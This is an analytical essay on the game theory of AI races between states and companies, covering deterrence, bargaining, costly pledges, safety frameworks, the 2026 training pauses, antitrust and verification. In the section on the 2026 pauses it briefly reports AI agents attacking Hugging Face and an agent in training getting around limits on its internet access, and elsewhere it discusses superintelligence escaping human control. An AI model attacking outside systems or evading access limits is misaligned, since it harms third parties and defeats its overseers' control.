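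*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes preserving peace through a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Since every state expects this, none should make such a bid.

Fearon's model shows why this might work. A rising state that expects an attack gets a payoff of 5.5 if it limits its growth and 4.5 if it goes ahead. The proposal depends on rivals being able to detect a bid for dominance in time and stop it without unacceptable losses. The rising state must also be able to show that it has held back. If it can't, the rival may attack anyway, and the rising state gains nothing by holding back.

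In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher objects that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. In the example, if an attack now had only a 35% chance of success, it would be worth 3, less than the peaceful offer of 3.25. The declining state would give in, and a rising state that knew this would have no reason to hold back.

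Mueller also argues that keeping American AI development vulnerable enough to reassure China would be hard, both physically and politically, because it is spread across many private companies and sites. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, works partly because missile defence is so hard that neither side can avoid being vulnerable. Mueller adds that threatening to answer sabotage with similar sabotage may not deter a state that is behind, because it would gladly sacrifice its own weaker project to stop its rival's stronger one. A state that expects to hide its part in an attack is also hard to deter, although an attack small enough to hide may do less damage.

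China might not want to attack. Mueller suggests China could let the Americans get to AGI first and then try to put the technology to better use. Sabotage would then be a mistake, because it would destroy work that China hoped to copy or steal.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, expects states to sabotage each other rather than be deterred by the threat of sabotage. His first model is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but they sabotage each other instead. Root disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues largely about the timing of decisions. Deterrence requires a state to see what its rival is doing before it decides whether to attack. If both choose at once in a single round, neither can make its attack depend on the other's behaviour.

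Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the rivalry worse: "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds, and strikes to forestall an attack. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because Abraham and colleagues found that repetition can sustain restraint. Fearon's 1995 paper describes one way it can fail to do so. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Neither can rely on punishing the other for cheating, because the victim would already be dead. A weapon that settled the contest in one blow could likewise leave a state unable to punish a rival that cheated.

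Root's last extension adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. These risks could make it worthwhile for the two countries to cooperate to stop AGI from spreading. Root is pessimistic because he assumes that a country benefits from sabotage even when its rival doesn't sabotage, but he thinks a large enough shared danger could change that.

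### How much the loser can lose

A state has less reason to attack, or to race, if coming second is bearable. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that it would be bearable for a nuclear power. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of South Korea, China or the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the issue.

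He allows that AI could change nuclear forces. If a perfect missile defence became possible, for instance, states could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory in advance. He points out that Russia's worries about American missile defence already seem to have contributed to its work on a nuclear-powered torpedo. Such responses would be expensive and dangerous, but the attacker's cities would still be at risk.

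If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons limit how bad the later peace can get for the declining state. In the power-shift example, suppose they guaranteed that state 39% of the prize in every later period. Peace would be worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 3.9 = 4.51, so the state would have no reason to fight now, however weak it later became in other ways. But nuclear threats are believable mainly in defence of vital interests, such as a country's territory or its government's survival, so they wouldn't guarantee a share of the AI economy. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take less important territory, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that become a threat in their own right.

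Mueller warns that a government may attack because of a mistaken belief. He wasn't replying to Fearon, but his warning exposes a weakness in relying on this argument. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning would actually fall only to 0.45, but its leaders have read predictions that AGI will make the winner of the race invincible, so they expect it to fall to 0.3. They will attack, with an expected payoff of 4.5, and give up a peace worth 4.6. Mueller therefore advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI can do for its armed forces. He admits that governments have little influence on these expectations compared with companies that attract investment by exaggerating.

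His conclusion is less gloomy than this suggests. States have often quarreled in the last 80 years but have rarely gone to war, and the damage a major war between great powers would do is obvious. He worries more about small attacks that look safe and then escalate, and about the kind of desperation that led Japan to attack the United States in 1941.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest a way to make coming second more bearable without a deal. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who reaches AGI first. In the model, these preparations would raise a state's later chance of winning and so reduce its reason to attack now. Rivals would not need to trust each other for this to work, but the preparations do little about harm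 that everyone shares.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, focuses on harm that rivals would share. They argue that a country which races risks being overtaken, starting a war or losing control of its AI. They cite Fearon's view that AI would not overturn nuclear deterrence, but reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Their distinctive premise is that superintelligence could follow soon after AGI and escape human control, in which case it would no longer matter which country had won.

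This third risk increases what both sides would gain from a deal, but it can also increase the temptation to sabotage. Suppose letting the rival rise brings a 20% chance that its AI escapes and leaves both states with nothing. The best peaceful offer in the example then falls from 3.25 to 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.8. A government that thinks its rival is careless therefore has another reason to attack the rival's project. Warnings about loss of control can encourage a deal only if the rival also has a believable way to slow down.

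### What the rivals could trade

A trade can make restraint more attractive by reducing the first-mover advantage, as in RAND's model. The table applies two trades of invented sizes to the running example, with a shared risk of 15.

| | Winner gets | Loser gets | Gain from racing | Threshold belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 100 | 40 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Winner shares access to its AGI | 90 | 60 | 6 | 0.6 |
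| Winner pays the loser 20 | 80 | 60 | 4 | 0.73 |

Sharing access means letting the loser use the winner's system, perhaps only for purposes such as medicine and research. This can create value because two countries can use the same AI at once. In the table, the loser gains more than the winner gives up. But the winner loses its monopoly and risks the loser copying the system or using it to develop weapons. Tighter limits reduce that risk but also make access worth less, especially if the winner can switch it off.

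Promising the loser a share of the gains is simpler but can cost a leader more. Two countries with equal chances of winning lose nothing on average by agreeing that the winner will pay the loser 20, since each is as likely to receive the money as to pay it. A country with an 80% chance of winning expects to lose 12, but it should still agree if the promise prevents a race, because it avoids a shared risk of 15. With a 90% chance, it expects to lose 16 and should refuse. A leader may therefore be least willing to make such an offer when its lead is largest.

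The winner would also have to pay after it had built AGI. If AGI made the winner overwhelmingly strong, nobody could force it to pay, so its promise would be least believable in the situation the loser feared most. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments, but that help would come too late for a deal meant to prevent the race. Mueller recommends rewards that continue only as long as the other side behaves well, in agreements that give each side little reason to break them.

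In the pact Stafford and Trager describe, the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous technology. They explain why regular payments may fail where sharing succeeds. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race, the leader pulls further ahead until the laggard can no longer catch up. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard, expecting this, refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to start racing again, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

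How far apart the leader and laggard must be for a pact to work depends on what is at stake. When ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. When those advances bring larger benefits and being first to transformative AI matters a great deal, the laggard has to be close enough to put pressure on the leader. In some cases the gap must be neither too large nor too small. Stafford and Trager find that the pact can hold even if neither side can perfectly verify the other's compliance, though better verification would help.

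Sharing also means that the two sides don't have to make the same discoveries twice, and it lets the laggard avoid mistakes the leader has already made. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular advances on a schedule.

Under the pact, the leader gives up part of its lead, which can affect safety as well as profits. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities and full enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.3 that gave away half of it would have to cut its safety from 0.3 to 0.15, unless the pact also halved the enmity. This is less of a problem if the laggard really has stopped working on the dangerous technology, which is why the pact requires it to stop in return.

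Some concessions also make the other side stronger in the next negotiation. In Fearon's example, Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Advanced chips and model weights could pose the same problem, because a country that receives them can build better AI and then demand more. Shared medical discoveries would carry less of this risk, but they would also be a smaller reward for giving up a race.

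The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the number of nuclear powers might grow quickly. About 40 countries could build the weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think that civilian help was an important reason that countries such as Egypt and Ukraine went without them. They acknowledge that alliances also played a part, and that critics blame the same help for spreading weapons technology. Helping a country run power stations doesn't necessarily bring it close to a bomb, whereas much of the knowledge behind a useful AI model would also help build a more dangerous one.

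The United States may have less to offer China than its lead suggests, because Chinese developers already learn a lot from American models without promising anything in return. It still controls things they can't easily copy, such as its best chips and unpublished methods. The American government could have made a small trade by allowing the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in exchange for restraint in AI development, but it asked for a share of the revenue instead.

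## What public commitments do to a rival's incentives

A company or government that can't reach a deal with its rival can still promise restraint on its own to try to make the rival less afraid. Whether this works depends on who else would have made the same promise.

Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be a racer or restrained, and the rival then publicly pledges restraint. The numbers here are made up for illustration. A restrained rival would make the pledge 90% of the time. If a racer loses nothing by pledging, 80% of racers would pledge too. Out of 100 restrained rivals and 100 racers, 90 and 80 would pledge, so the chance that a rival who pledges is a racer is 80/170, or 47%. If a racer would lose a lot by pledging and only 20% of racers would do it, the chance is 20/110, or 18%.

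With a threshold belief of 0.2, as in the running example from RAND's model, only the costly pledge stops the race, and only barely. If more than 22.5% of racers were willing to make that pledge, the government would still do better to race.

A demanding pledge also makes silence stronger evidence that a rival is a racer. A rival that doesn't make the easy pledge is 67% likely to be a racer, compared with 89% for a rival that doesn't make the demanding one. A restrained company that stays silent for some other reason, such as its lawyers' advice, will therefore look more dangerous than it is.

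### Tied hands and sunk costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make their statements costly. They can *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for instance because voters would punish them. Or they can *sink costs* by paying now for something like mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that the reasoning that rules out bluffing doesn't seem to work in some real cases.

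A public pledge that ties a country's hands can change its incentive to race as well as reveal whether it is a racer. In RAND's model with a shared risk of 10, a country gets 72 from racing alone and 70 from joint restraint, so both countries race. If each would lose 3 by breaking a public pledge, racing alone would bring only 69, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, in which each country prefers restraint if the other also holds back. The countries would still need a lot of trust, because each would race if it thought the probability of the other racing was above 0.1.

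A public commitment prevents racing only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the gain. If the winner got 1,000 instead of 100, racing alone would gain a country 182, and few leaders would give that up to avoid embarrassment. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises this objection about the United States, which might gain overwhelming power through AI. It adds that American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the country benefits, and that a dominant state could ignore foreign opinion. The people who made the promise may also change their minds or lose office.

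According to the paper, sunk costs are even less likely to reassure a rival. Any state on its way to overwhelming power wants to avoid being attacked before it gets there. An aggressive state gains more from being left alone than a restrained one does, because it plans to use its power against its rivals, so it will accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept.

That argument is convincing for money but less so for time, because a pause gives up part of the lead, and the lead is worth more to a state that plans to exploit it.

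CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and added two more kinds of cost. *Instalment costs* are future costs the sender can't avoid, such as the cost of continuing to account for the chips in data centres. *Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can earn them back later. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests a version in which a state places assets in escrow and gets them back only if it keeps its promise.

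Some of CSET's examples are steps that even a developer intent on racing would be willing to take. Large test facilities, which CSET lists as a sunk cost, are useful to any developer that wants to know what its models can do. A better example is Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back its chatbot Claude, which gave up a chance to be first. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and other companies hurried to catch up. Anthropic had said little about the delay at the time, so it couldn't reassure rivals who didn't know about it.

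### Starting with something small

If a large concession is too risky, a state can begin with a small one. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd found that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He applied this to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million men and withdraw thousands of tanks from eastern Europe, without demanding anything in return. These cuts would have seriously weakened any plan to invade western Europe.

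*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes and tests Kydd's model. Two players choose twice whether to cooperate, and the payoffs in the first round are a scaled copy of those in the second. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a partner who cooperates, while a hostile player gets the reverse. Either type loses 1 if its partner exploits it, and both players get 0 if neither cooperates. Each player knows only its own type.

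If the first round is trivial, a hostile player will behave well in it and cheat in the second. If the first round is too important, a benign player won't dare to cooperate. Let t be the chance that the other player is benign. The payoffs imply that the first round separates the two types if its stakes are between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times those of the second:

| Chance that the other player is benign | Smallest first round in which a hostile player cheats at once | Largest first round in which a benign player cooperates |
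|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | no limit |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1/5 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 1/10 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Kydd concluded that a suitable first step always exists, however little the players trust each other. The table is consistent with this, but at low levels of trust the range of suitable steps is so narrow that a real government would be unlikely to choose one.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game for small sums. Benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as the model predicts. Fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round were benign when that round was worth a fifth of the second, compared with nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much as the second. But players cooperated much less often than the model predicts, so initial distrust hindered cooperation more than Kydd had expected.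 When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players ended up in conflict 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

Governments have a harder task than these students because nobody tells them the odds or the stakes. The last round of an AI race may also have much higher stakes than any round before it. If AGI decides who dominates the world, a hostile rival can cooperate at every early step and cheat at the end. Small steps such as sharing incident reports may build trust between rivals who compete for customers, but they show little about whether a rival will keep cooperating once it has a chance to dominate.

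### Promises with conditions

An actor that promises restraint unconditionally is exposed if its rival races. The promise can also embolden an ambitious rival, as pacifist states do in Balsgaard's model. A *conditional commitment* holds only while named rivals show the same restraint. An actor that promises to match its rival takes a precaution only after the rival has taken it.

The running example, with a shared risk of 15, shows how much protection a condition gives. A country that holds back throughout while its rival races loses 12. If it can start racing as soon as it notices, it loses less. The table assumes that the loss builds up evenly over the race:

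| How much of the race passes before it notices | Loss | Threshold belief |
|---|---|---|
| all of it, or the promise is unconditional | 12 | 0.2 |
| half | 6 | 0.33 |
| a quarter | 3 | 0.5 |
| a tenth | 1.2 | 0.71 |

A country that would notice cheating early can therefore hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. But the rival learns less from that country's promise, because a country determined to race can make the same promise and expect to find an excuse to abandon it.

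Matching a rival's cooperation has a similar drawback. *Trust Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which a state that reliably returns cooperation gives even hostile rivals a reason to cooperate. The state gets more restraint now but learns less about which rivals will continue it later. If the race is nearly over, knowing a rival's intentions may matter more to the state than a few months of restraint.

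Conditional promises become dangerous when every company makes them. Suppose that each of five companies has a 10% chance each year of relaxing its precautions for its own reasons, or of appearing to do so. If their promises are unconditional, an average of 0.5 companies will relax per year. If each promise lapses as soon as any rival relaxes, there is a 41% chance that all five will have relaxed within a year, and a 65% chance within two.

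A pause that requires everyone to join is also hard to start. If a company will pause only if five rivals do, and each is 80% likely to agree, the pause has a one-in-three chance of happening. Fudan University describes a proposal of this sort, in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, subject to verification. The reasoning was that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. Tech Trenches dismissed a June 2026 Anthropic pledge that applied only if every rival did the same as "a pledge that never has to be kept". A condition that required most rivals to join, rather than all, would be harder to dismiss.

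Penalties can also make developers keep their promises. In a 2022 model by The Anh Han and colleagues, developers choose whether to sign a binding pledge to develop AI safely, and other signatories or an institution punish those who sign and then break it. Punishing every risk-taker can do harm in this model, because some risky innovation benefits society. Punishing only those who break the pledge avoids this, since a developer with a good reason to take risks need not sign. The result depends on punishment, and AI companies' public promises have mostly carried no penalty beyond criticism.

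### The clauses in company frameworks

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. The clauses Brundage noted, which let OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic relax their safeguards if others did, had different conditions.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more careful than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote more loosely in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

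Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Fear had such a strong effect in RAND's model because the model also assumed that a second racer adds little danger.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more careful than the offending rival is the most useful of these conditions. If every company had to meet it, standards could fall towards those of the worst developer but not below them. However, each company decides for itself whether the conditions are met, and outsiders can't easily compare two companies' internal safeguards.

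In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a developer that is far ahead can be cautious, but fear does most damage in a close race, where no company has a significant lead. American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Amodei's November essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

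Anthropic's old pledge evidently had not constrained the company much. Anthropic could rewrite it without breaking any law, and nine months later it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Some investors may even have preferred the company without the pledge. Rivals who had relied on the pledge learned that a company can abandon a sincere promise when its view of the competition changes.

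### The pauses and promises of 2026

The employees' letter of July 2026 asked for help with slowing down together but committed no company to anything. The companies' own steps since then differ in what they cost and who can check them:

| Step | What it cost | Who could check it | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | two weeks of one kind of training, then a wider halt with no fixed end | mainly OpenAI | Anthropic reported a partial pause on 31 August |
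| Support for a slower pace, 12 September | almost nothing | there was little to check | Meta's chief executive disagreed |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | some secrecy | the evaluators | OpenAI promised to match it |
| White House accord, 29 September | little | auditors hired by the companies | six companies signed together |
| Anthropic's training delay, made public in October | at least six weeks | mainly Anthropic | Google kept releasing models |

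OpenAI paused once after its agents attacked Hugging Face and again after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic paused some riskier training after incidents involving its own models. Even a company committed to racing would stop to repair a system it couldn't control, so these pauses were weak evidence of either company's intentions.

On 12 September, after Amodei published his first essay on the subject, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They gave up little by saying so. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to acting on it. It also reported that OpenAI had put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety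 work. The delay might leave OpenAI with less money for computing power, but the company may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested a few days later that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His objection to joint restraint would still have been enough to prevent a pause that required every company to join.

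Amodei's offer of embedded evaluators was more informative. These are independent people given access much like an employee's so they can check whether a company follows its own safety rules. A company with something to hide loses more by admitting them, which is what a costly signal requires. Amodei committed Anthropic without waiting for other companies, and he reports that it has since begun working with evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. The promise to match seems to have worked because one company was willing to go first, but it covered openness, not the pace of development.

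Anthropic's training delay is the most interesting case because the company says no incident caused it. Suppose that a company is three months ahead of one rival, and that each company's finishing date has a standard deviation of three months. The leader would finish first about 76% of the time. If a delay made it finish six weeks later, that would fall to about 64%. A company that valued winning at 60 would lose about 7 on average, and one that valued it at 200 would lose about 24. The delay would therefore be a costly signal, because a company that values winning more loses more by delaying.

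The actual signal is weaker. Anthropic's main stated purposes were to improve the new model's alignment and to protect its weights, and a committed racer would also want to stop rivals from stealing its model. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, as Mynavi News reported, which would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also kept selling models and, according to Tech Trenches, released two new ones on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

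Tech Trenches concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law therefore constrained the company more than an essay could, but it only required Anthropic to describe its decision accurately. Anthropic remained free to choose how long the delay would last.

The share price rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's essay. Investors might have expected the delay to cost the company little, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day. If investors reward a company for announcing restraint, a company that intends to keep racing has more reason to announce it too, so rivals learn less from the announcement.

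Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable successors. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. The two-week wait is a small first step of the kind Kydd had in mind. Only a much longer wait would deter a company that expected AI to start building its own successors soon. Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days.

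### Did one pause cause another?

The Hugging Face attack alarmed everybody at once, so the pauses could have come close together without restraint spreading from one company to the next. If a shared alarm gives each of two companies a 50% chance of pausing within a month, whatever the other does, both will pause in that month a quarter of the time. The companies' statements of support in September also have several possible causes. Huamani and Chan note that the statements followed both Amodei's essay and a dire warning from a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic.

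The order of events is also weak evidence of whether Google responded to Anthropic's delay. Google launched the last of its new Gemini 4 models on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. It seems to have acted first if the delay is dated from Amodei's essay of 30 November, but to have gone ahead three weeks after learning that a competitor had slowed down if the delay is dated from the prospectus. In either case, Google must have done most of the work on that model earlier. To find out whether Google responded, an observer would need to know when it started training its next model and when it had planned to start.

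Better evidence would be a company that slowed down when a rival did, without having had an incident of its own, and sped up again when the rival resumed. A company's internal discussions could also show whether its managers had the rival in mind. The closest thing to a direct reply to Amodei's November essay came a few hours later, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement. UA.News reports that they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. The proposal concerns where to stop and would not require OpenAI to delay anything now.

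The pauses may still have had an effect, because a pause can make a rival less likely to speed up, and nobody can observe an acceleration that was prevented. But the public record gives a worried government little reason to assume that its own restraint would lead others to show restraint.

### The White House accord and competition law

Companies can avoid the problem of going first by making promises together. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia did so in the White House accord of 29 September. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, bring in outside auditors and have a board committee oversee all of this work.

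AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* objects that the accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout and has no penalties. It also claims that every signatory already had such controls. If so, signing required no change, and a company determined to race would have signed as readily as any other. The criticism that the accord had no deadlines is now out of date. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. It would at least be easy to notice if a company missed these dates.

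The accord is about controls and has no provision for slowing down. A joint promise to slow down could be illegal, because American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could look like one.

An agreement among AI companies to slow down might violate antitrust law even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies defending a slowdown would be making a similar argument. A court might be more lenient towards shared safety standards, and Congress has given joint research and standard-setting some protection, but a shared limit on pace is closer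 to what the law was written to prevent.

Even a public conditional promise carries some legal risk. In 2004 Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, told investors on a conference call that it would stop fighting for its only rival's customers if the rival left Valassis's customers alone. The Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law, treated this as an invitation to collude. A promise about safety is different from one about prices, but a cautious lawyer might still tell a company to announce only what it would do whatever its rivals did. Competition law thus discourages the clearest kinds of conditional commitment.

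Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman, has called the companies' safety campaign a way to lock out competitors, according to AI Central. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Amodei wants a narrow waiver from antitrust law, and that four AI laboratories face an antitrust suit. A waiver would let companies discuss a joint slowdown but wouldn't require them to carry it out.

A US law that set the same waiting period for every developer wouldn't require them to agree with each other. It would also protect a careful company from less careful American rivals, as the clauses in company frameworks try to do. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so opponents could still argue that the United States would be restricting only itself.

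### Promises to win

Some public commitments make a rival more afraid. Suppose 90% of committed racers and 60% of conditional racers would vow to win the AI race, because the vow is popular at home. After hearing the vow, a government that had thought its rival equally likely to be either should raise its estimate that the rival is a committed racer only from 50% to 60%.

Real audiences may overreact. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) surveyed a representative sample of Americans and found that they took another state's aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility, even when it mobilised only a small part of its army, but doubted its conciliatory gestures. If officials share this bias and treat the vow as one that only 20% of conditional racers would make, their estimate will rise to 82%. Kim did not survey officials, who may know more than the public but also have reasons to prepare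 for the worst.

A vow to win also constrains the speaker, but by making restraint harder. After Trump's remark that "Whoever wins SI wins", his opponents would find it easier to describe any agreement to slow down as a defeat. A conditional racer that makes such a vow for domestic reasons may find it hard to hold back later, even if its rival does.

One speaker can also send both messages at once. In a November essay, Amodei called for a slower pace but also wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His plan includes coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls. Keeping the controls makes coordination more acceptable to an American politician, but a Chinese official may see the whole plan as a way for America to win more safely. CSET warns that signals sent together can contradict each other, and China's description of the appeal as a "Cold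 War tactic" suggests that these did.

A promise meant to reassure China would have to cover what the United States would do after winning the race. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how they want their models to behave. The rule would hinder an aggressive government but barely affect a restrained one. But developers can't yet make their models follow such rules reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply train away a model's refusals. China would also have to believe that the United States had no secret model without the rule.

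## What verification can show a fearful rival

A government that doubts its rival's promise can ask to check it. *Verification* covers every means of checking, from spy satellites to inspectors in data centres. It weakens the incentive to race because a country that can check has less reason to fear that its rival is cheating, and the rival has less reason to cheat if it expects to be caught. Even Roussel and colleagues, who argue for a moratorium, accept that a lack of verification might prevent one.

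### The cost of a false alarm

Take the running example again, with a shared risk of 15 and a threshold belief of 0.2. Suppose a country thinks there is an 18% chance that its rival is racing, so it holds back, but only just. It then sends inspectors, who catch 70% of racers and wrongly flag 10% of restrained countries. (These error rates are invented for illustration.) Out of 1,000 such rivals, the results would be:

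| | Inspectors raise an alarm | Inspectors find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Rival is racing | 126 | 54 |
| Rival is restrained | 82 | 738 |

After a clean result, the chance that the rival is racing falls to 54/792, or 7%. After an alarm, it rises to 126/208, or 61%. Any alarm therefore restarts the race, although about two in five are false. Four inspections a year with the same error rates would have a 34% chance of wrongly flagging a restrained country at least once.

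False alarms cancel most of the benefit of inspection. Without inspection, the country holds back and has an expected payoff of 65.1. With inspection, if it races only after an alarm and a wrongly accused rival then races in return, its expected payoff is 65.4. Catching 90% of racers instead of 70% would raise this to 65.9, but cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% would raise it to 66.5.

The country could also investigate an alarm before acting on it. If a second, independent inspection with the same error rates found nothing, the chance that the rival was racing would still be 34%, and it would take another clean result to bring it below the threshold. A more thorough follow-up, which caught 95% of racers and wrongly flagged only 2% of restrained countries, could lower the chance to 7% in one visit if it found nothing. It would probably need more access than the rival had first agreed to,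 so the two sides should settle the terms before there is a dispute.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists steps a government could take after an ambiguous finding. It could ask for an explanation, investigate, demand more intrusive checks at one site, ask for a temporary shutdown there or impose a partial penalty. It could use the new channel for AI incidents between Washington and Beijing to ask for the explanation. These steps take time, and a country has that time only if a short delay won't lose it the race. In the earlier example of conditional promises, a country that could detect racing within a tenth of the race had a threshold of 71%, so it could keep holding back at 61% while it investigated.

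### Making cheating a bad bet

Verification can restrain even countries that would otherwise be committed racers. With a shared risk of 10, a country gets 72 from racing alone, 70 from joint restraint and 60 from a joint race. If the rival has a chance d of discovering the racing early enough to race just as hard, cheating brings 72 − 12d on average, which is less than 70 when d is above one sixth. Even undetected cheating gains only 2 over joint restraint, so a fairly weak inspection is enough to deter it.

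In general, the share of cheats that inspectors catch in time, d, has to be above 1 − c/G, where c is the shared risk and G is the gain from racing. If the winner got 1,000 instead of 100, G would be 192 and inspectors would have to catch 95% of cheats in time. Rivals therefore need almost perfect verification if they think AGI will decide everything, but much less if they expect a modest prize.

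False alarms also weaken this effect, and inspections would deter no one if inspectors flagged honest countries as often as cheating ones. If inspectors wrongly flag a restrained country 10% of the time and a joint race follows, restraint is worth 69, and d has to be above 25% instead of 17%.

### What else the inspectors see

Arms control is rare, even though checking can help this much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. In the paper's model, one state might secretly arm and the other might inspect it. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter secret arming, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. For example, an inspector who searches a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. No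 deal is possible if the access needed to reassure one side would endanger the other.

Without this trade-off, the two states in the model could always make a deal with imperfect inspections, however tempting it was to cheat.

In the running example, a small leak of information about the rival's methods is enough to ruin a deal. With a shared risk of 15, a country that races against a restrained rival wins 70% of the time and has an expected value of 67, compared with 70 from joint restraint. If its inspectors learned enough about the rival's methods to raise its chance of winning above 75%, racing would be worth more than 70, and the country would prefer to race even if the inspectors had confirmed that the rival was holding back.

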